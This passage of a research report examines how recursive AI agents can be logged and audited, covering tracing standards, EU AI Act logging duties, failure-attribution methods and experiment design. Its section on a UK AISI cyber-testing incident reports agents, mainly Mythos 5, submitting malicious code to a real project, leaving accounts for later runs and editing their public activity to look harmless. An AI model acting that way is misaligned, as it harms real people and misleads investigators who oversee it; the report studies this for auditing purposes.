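Their evidence about existing agent software is less direct. They scanned the code of six well-known open-source projects and got 617 security findings, 64% of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that software with such basic gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy audit evidence. That is plausible, but a project can have an insecure tool and still keep good logs. The count may also include many false alarms. When they scanned a seventh project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the same scanner,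 automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because the scanner had flagged access that the project deliberately grants its plug-ins.

There is stronger evidence that better records add little delay. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed entry, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, whereas a model's reply typically takes one to thirty seconds. It works with 14 agent frameworks, so developers don't need a particular recursion scheme to use it. Aegis records which component made a call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. Nian and colleagues built both Aegis and the scanner, and haven't yet done a complete audit of a deployed system.

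### How developers record runs today

Many developers record runs with the OpenTelemetry standard. Its basic unit is the span, which records an operation's start time, end time and status, and usually links to the operation that started it. These links connect the spans of one run into a tree.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies how to label the spans of an AI agent. It defines separate span types for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool, and a related document covers model calls. The conventions are still in "Development" status, and OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, so details may change.

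By default, this gives a developer the structure of a tree without most of its text. The conventions have a field for the messages sent to a model, but the database company Greptime (2026) explains that developers have to turn on the capture of prompts and replies in the main software for recording calls to OpenAI's models. Tool-call arguments and results are optional too. The default settings are a poor basis for inspection, since five AI models almost never found the cause of a failure when Zhu and Pu gave them only a cautious selection of standard fields.

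An agent's identity fields contain its identifier, name and version. TinyFish, a company that has published a commentary on the conventions, points out that a developer can use these to identify which software ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what limits. An organisation that needs this information has to add it itself.

A ROMA run recorded this way would keep its parent links. But the dependencies between sibling tasks are in the Planner's output, so they would be lost with the rest of the optional text unless the developer stored them separately. Merges would look like any other model call. An RLM's sub-calls could also appear as a tree, each one below the code that made it. With the default settings, the two records would therefore look much the same to an auditor, with nested operations, their times and little explanation.

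*An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents A²E, which attaches a monitor to nine agent frameworks and turns their activity into OpenTelemetry-style spans for agents, chains of steps, model calls, tools and skills. The monitor records inputs, outputs, errors, timing and which operation started which. For each task, A²E also saves a shorter record with the final answer, the run's status and the tool calls in order.

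Despite its name, A²E is mainly for evaluating agents. It scores them on planning, tool use, safety, cost and the correctness of their answers, and lets researchers compare frameworks across 23 benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe its traces as a causal account of behaviour, but the parent links in them don't record dependencies. The read-only display prevents people browsing the results from changing them by accident, but an outside auditor would still need a way to check that nobody had changed the database behind it.

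### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, so the same ROMA or RLM software could be high-risk when it screens applicants but not when it compares annual reports.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations where the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisations that use it. The Act specifies the contents of logs in detail only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of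 each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

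Articles 12 and 19 of the Act require logs of events, but they do not require a record of the model's reasons or a tree of tasks, and they do not mention signatures or hashes. A flat log or an RLM's log could therefore comply. However, Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a regulator might argue that nobody can trace a recursive agent's risks without knowing which task started which. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but an organisation could provide that without storing the model's written reasoning.

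These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026).

### An investigation by the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI models' hacking skills when some agents acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28. Staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had submitted malicious code to a public software project, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The transcripts already existed when the alert came, but no test-specific monitoring was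 checking them.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 actions outside the test's scope in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

The transcripts showed what the agents did, in what order, and what they wrote about it. The review also found that misconfigured task instructions in some runs led the agent to believe wrongly that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. That didn't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent acted similarly in some runs with the right instructions. Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet in this way, so there was no written rule that a program could have checked the log against, and investigators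 had to judge what the test allowed.

Two other findings show how little an auditor can learn from the structure of a single run. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and agents in later runs used them. A separate execution tree for each run would not have shown this connection. An agent also edited some of its earlier public activity to make it look harmless, which could have misled an investigator who relied on what was still online. Logs therefore need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

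The transcripts could not settle why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. It had referred to its targets as "personas", which suggested that it took them for simulated characters in the test. If so, the behaviour might have been an honest mistake. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before it submitted the code:

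1. They condensed the transcript into a summary with the same process the original test had used to keep long runs within the model's memory.
2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the tools' responses and no connection to the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summary and asked it about the target and the limits of the test.

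After about four edits, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it went ahead in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

These results are evidence against the model having made an honest mistake. If its belief that the target was simulated had driven its behaviour, evidence against that belief should have changed the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it carry on with the task. A reader of the original transcript would have seen only a stated reason followed by an action.

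The replays have their own weaknesses. The investigators relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and they note that it is unclear how to verify either. They also say they couldn't have understood the incident at all without the reasoning. A model may also behave differently if it notices that the tools are simulated, so they left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays.

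An execution tree might have helped investigators find the important steps sooner, but it couldn't have replaced the replay experiment. The replay required the text the model had seen up to the key moment, which a complete log of any agent can provide.

Investigators also need to know that they have all the transcripts. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts for similar incidents and reported three. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, the company noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. AISI has searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. With that many transcripts, investigators probably need an index of runs, showing which had internet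 access, more urgently than a better layout for each run.

### When the log is lost

Sometimes only an agent's final text survives, for example when someone has copied it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives*, released in March 2026, presents a fallback called Implicit Execution Tracing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens it writes. The pattern is too faint for a reader to notice, but an auditor with the keys can calculate how well each passage fits each agent. The software scores 64 tokens at a time and looks for places where the best-matching agent changes.

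In texts written by teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the text scored below 33%.

Finding the cause of a failure was much harder. In the same work, a small language model was asked which agent was responsible for failures in Who&When logs. It scored between 33% and 54% when the agents' names were intact, depending on how it searched the log. After the names were removed, it was right in at most 4.2% of cases, or 21.5% to 24.5% when given the recovered identities.

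The method requires every agent to cooperate while it writes and an auditor to hold a registry of the keys. Rewriting the text also weakens the pattern. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and the tests didn't cover deliberate attempts to remove or forge the pattern. Even a perfect result would show only which agent wrote each passage and the order of the passages, not the tree of calls, the tools the agents used or any approvals.

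The method would be particularly difficult to apply to ROMA, because the final answer would carry the Aggregator's pattern instead of the Executors', and a result such as "energy: 4.1%" is far too short to identify which agent wrote it. The method would work better where ordinary code joins the answers without rewording them, as in some λ-RLM plans.

### Privacy, secrets and storage

A full record may contain customers' personal details, confidential documents and the passwords an agent used. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* let recording software capture prompts but required a way to turn this off, partly for privacy. Turning it off protects users but also removes the inputs that AI readers of TraceElephant needed most.

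Nian and colleagues recognise that complete records can conflict with data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest recording selectively, redacting or encrypting entries, and replacing some content with hashes, but they haven't established which of these methods would preserve enough for an audit. A hash of an annual report could later prove which version an agent had read, provided someone still had the report. But hashing a phone number offers little privacy, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

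Deleting personal data can also conflict with tamper protection, since removing a name from a hash-chained entry breaks the chain. Developers can avoid this by storing the sensitive text separately and putting only a suitably protected hash of it in the chain. They can then delete the text and still show that nobody changed the remaining entries.

Restricting access is another option. In the AISI investigation, a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could study the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the unredacted transcripts. Software can also replace each password or access key with its own placeholder throughout, so readers can see that two steps used the same key without seeing the key itself.

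Storage is a smaller problem for a single run. The 3.75 million tokens in the price-rise example come to roughly 15 megabytes of plain text, about as much as a few photographs. A log grows faster when the agent sends its whole history to the model at every step and the log saves each prompt in full. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the run contains 200,000 tokens of new text, but the log holds about 10 million. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards removes most of the repetition, but an auditor must still be able to rebuild the exact prompt for any step.

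## What a direct comparison would have to measure

No published study seems to have compared how easily readers can inspect explicit and implicit recursion using the same model and tasks. *One Step at a Time* (2026) comes nearest. It distinguishes advisory decomposition, where the model controls the order of steps, from enforced decomposition, where a server does, and measures the consistency and auditability of the enforced kind. But ROMA and an RLM differ in more than what controls the order of steps. Yang and colleagues made a closely matched comparison between a recursive model and one that reasons in one continuous text, giving both the same transformer design, but they measured how well each generalised.

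Designers of model-written recursion also claim that their systems are auditable. *RVLM* (2026) describes a system that writes recursive code to analyse images. The system logs every prompt, piece of code and output, and the paper argues that anyone with the same model weights, inputs and session state can replay a run exactly.

### Separating recursion from display

A two-by-two experiment would vary how the agent recurses and how the reader sees the run:

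| | Flat log | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed planner, such as ROMA | All entries in time order | The same entries, nested by task |
| Model's own code, such as an RLM | All entries in time order | The same entries, with each call under the code that made it |

ROMA's claim amounts to comparing a planner's tree with a log of the model's code. The two differ in both the kind of recursion and the display, so if readers diagnose problems better with the tree, either difference could be the reason. To separate these effects, a study would show each kind of run both as a tree and as a log. It could then compare the two kinds of recursion in the same display, and the two displays on the same runs. It could also test whether a tree helps more with a planner's runs than with runs of the model's code, as it might if readers need written task descriptions to navigate the tree.

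The flat log and the tree must contain the same text for a given run. The log should therefore keep each entry's parent and dependencies as ordinary fields, and the tree should use those fields only to arrange the entries. For a ROMA run, both displays should include the task descriptions, because ROMA writes them as part of its recursion. Adding summaries only to the tree would mix their effect with that of the tree layout, as in the CodeTracer experiment.

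Both systems must use the same base model, because a stronger model writes clearer plans and code and makes different mistakes. They also need equally careful prompts, since Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples change how an RLM splits a task. Readers need the same time limit, or the same token budget if they are AI models. Otherwise one display might seem better only because readers spent longer on it.

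Task success is harder to match. Suppose ROMA solves 80% of the tasks and the RLM 60%. ROMA would fail mostly on the hardest tasks, while the RLM would also fail on some easier ones, where a reader can spot a wrong result more quickly. The RLM's logs might then look easier to inspect for reasons unrelated to recursion. The two systems would also fail in different ways. In one of Wang's runs with two levels of recursion, the model spent over 12 minutes writing sub-calls and never gave the answer in the required form. Experimenters could avoid much of this by choosing tasks that both systems solve and planting the same fault in each.

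The mix of sound and failed runs must also be the same for both systems. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors on runs by several agents. All the failed runs came from three weaker agents, and 18 of the 25 sound runs came from a stronger one, so a supervisor could have guessed the outcome from the agent's style. The paper checked for this and found no sign of it, but ROMA and RLM logs look so different that, if the mix differed, a reader could guess the outcome from a log's style much more easily.

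### Planting faults

Experimenters can't score a diagnosis unless they know the true cause, and human labels are a poor substitute. *DoVer* reports that 14 of the 29 human labels it reviewed from Who&When were uncertain, and that GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

Fault injection doesn't need labels. The experimenter takes a successful run, changes one step and lets the agent continue. If the run now fails, the changed step is the presumed cause. In the price-rise example, the experimenter could make both ROMA and the RLM read one energy company's missing figure as zero. Other faults, such as a missing subtask or a faulty loop in one system, have no exact counterpart in the other.

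A replay that fails after a fault is injected might have failed without the fault too. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a method for improving agents' scaffolds, therefore replays the unmodified run first and injects a fault only if that replay succeeds. Several unmodified replays would be safer, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time.

Planted faults can also be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple program to score the wording of each step without comparing it with any other. On runs from Who&When Pro, a collection with planted faults, the program found the faulty step in all 311 runs by one agent and 95.2% of those by another. GPT-4.1, given whole runs, found it in 58.8% of the first agent's runs. In another collection, a similar program was more accurate than GPT-4.1 on planted faults (65.7% against 48.1%) but less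 accurate on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%).

A reader who notices odd wording hasn't necessarily understood the run. The experiment should therefore include natural failures and report their results separately.

### Re-running from a suspected step

For a natural failure, an experimenter can use counterfactual replay, which returns the run to the moment before a suspected mistake, corrects the mistake and lets the agent continue. Three published methods use it in different ways.

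Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used it to label failures automatically. An AI model given the correct answer proposed a correction to each step in turn, from the first step onward. They labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the cause. This method and fault injection gave them more than 2,000 labelled runs, which they used to train a small diagnostic model. Without access to the correct answers, the model identified the step that caused the failure in 37.3% of Who&When's short logs and 20.7% of its long ones. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8% and 19.0%.

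These labels can be wrong by chance, because one successful re-run is enough to label a step as the cause. If every re-run had a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, and ten harmless steps came before the real cause, the chance of labelling one of those ten by mistake would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

*DoVer* divides a run wherever the agent makes a new plan, guesses a cause of failure in each part, and edits the plan or an instruction. It then re-runs the agent three times. The re-runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on Who&When tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on mathematics problems. Of 99 guesses on one set of Who&When tasks, DoVer confirmed 16, partly confirmed 5 and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, often because the agent didn't carry out the edited instruction.

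*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks a suspected step, replays the run with a correction designed for that diagnosis, and uses any change in the outcome to revise the diagnosis. On four tests, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same diagnosing model, with the largest gains on structured tool use.

Chen and colleagues found that re-running raised average step-level accuracy on TraceElephant only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more correct answers in 220 failures. The gain may be small partly because the method covered only three further steps after each change, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) note in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*.

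Re-running an agent with a correction requires a control, because agents sometimes recover by themselves. Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's original action from the same step and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the correction. When they replayed original actions from randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. After the subtraction, the best of 13 models still raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. However, the correction may have worked by repairing the damage after the step that caused it.

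Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted failed runs from many steps to estimate the chance of success after each one. If V(t) is the chance after step t, the loss at that step is V(t − 1) − V(t). The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps that four AI judges had blamed for failures. In some runs it fell gradually, so no single step accounted for the failure.

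*Before the Fall* reports that, of 25 natural failures, 5 were already lost at the start and 7 gave unstable results. An answer sheet that always lists one step would mark a careful reader wrong in such cases.

Restarts also take a lot of compute. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run, so a large experiment could probably use restarts on only a sample of its natural failures.

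#### Checking the replay

All these methods assume that the restored run is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. The final result was the same in every case, so a check on outcomes alone would have missed the problem.

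According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, neither DoVer nor REFLECT reports how closely its replays match the original run. A comparison of recursive agents should report this for each system. It should also report how many runs it had to discard, since Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94. If an RLM's programming session were harder to restore than a ROMA node, discarding the runs that could not be replayed would leave an easier set of RLM runs.

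### What to ask the readers

Readers in the experiment should name the component and the step that caused the failure, and the kind of failure it was. These answers should be scored separately because *VERSE* found that reading a trace reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the step. The experiment should also record how long each answer took, right or wrong. Otherwise, a display that encourages quick guesses might seem efficient.

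Before learning the result, each reader should state how likely their diagnosis is to be correct. Readers are well calibrated if about 80% of the diagnoses they rate as 80% likely are correct. This would show whether a tidy tree makes people more confident in their mistakes, as one display seemed to in the existing user studies.

Some of the runs must be sound, and readers shouldn't know which. Two GPT-6 models in Shen and colleagues' tests reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, while a human annotator did so in one. A successful run can still contain a harmless slip, so readers should judge whether the final result is wrong and, if so, identify the step that made it wrong.

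Other runs should have records that don't contain enough information to identify the cause. Zhu and Pu's method would produce these by hiding whatever distinguishes two runs with different causes, and the reader should then decline to name a cause. The experiment must also count refusals on answerable cases, because a reader who always declined would score perfectly on this measure.

Ease of auditing would need to be measured separately from ease of inspection. Two auditors would work independently from the same record, and each would write an account of what the agent did, whether it followed the rules and who authorised it. The experimenters would compare the accounts with each other and with the known facts. Some records should lack an approval or contain an altered entry, to test whether the auditors notice.

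A direct comparison would have to measure more than agreement between annotators. In Shen and colleagues' study, two annotators, a human and Claude Opus 5.5, chose the same answer in 15 of 30 failed runs, more often than either agreed with any of the AI judges. But at five of the ten human-labeled steps that were tested, the agent's chance of success hadn't dropped.

### How many cases

Suppose readers find the right step in 30% of cases with one kind of recursion and 40% with the other. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test) and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.4 and an average p of 0.35, the standard formula for the number of cases in each group is:

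```
n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²
  = (1.322 + 0.565)² / 0.01
  ≈ 356
```

The experiment therefore needs about 356 independent cases for each kind of recursion, or 712 in all, and each set can be split equally between the two displays. But testing whether a tree helps by 10 points with one kind of recursion and not at all with the other takes about 680 cases in each of the four conditions, or about 2,700 in total.

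Showing each run as a tree and as a log, to different readers, could reduce the number of runs needed because it removes differences in difficulty between runs. If readers diagnosed 20% of the runs correctly only with the tree and 10% only with the log, about 234 runs would be enough.

Answers from the same person are correlated, since someone who is good at reading code will tend to do well on all of them. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between them. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The 356 cases become about 1,000, or 100 people in each group instead of 36. Most of the existing user studies had far fewer participants.

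Cases can also be related in other ways, such as coming from the same task. Shen and colleagues estimated that 81% of the judges' labels fell after the main drop in the chance of success or at a step with no drop. Accounting for labels that came from the same task widened the 95% interval from 75–87% to 70–92%. Similarly, asking one AI model about the same run ten times measures its consistency on that run, and even testing it on 356 different runs measures only how well that model reads them.

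### Which results would settle the claim

These invented scores show how the four conditions could separate the possible explanations:

| Planner, log | Planner, tree | Code, log | Code, tree | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% | Explicit recursion helps in either display |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | Explicit recursion helps, but only with a tree |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% | Only the display matters |
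| 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | Implicit recursion is easier to inspect |

Scores near 30% in all four conditions would also count against the claim, provided the experiment was large enough to rule out a meaningful difference. Canale and Soulis had 62 failures and found no reliable difference between any two of their 13 models, but their margins of error were about 10 points either way, so they could have missed a real one. If the true rates were both 35%, ruling out a difference of 10 points would take about 390 cases in each group, and 5 points would take about 1,560.

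A tree could help engineers find more faults but also lead them to raise more false alarms, or it could help two auditors agree without making their account more accurate. Experimenters should therefore choose one main outcome for the claim about inspection and another for the claim about auditing before they see the data.

Results for planted and natural faults may also differ. If readers found identical planted faults equally often in both systems but found a larger share of the natural faults in ROMA, then ROMA's mistakes would be easier to find even though its records were no easier to read. That would still be a good reason for an engineer to choose ROMA.
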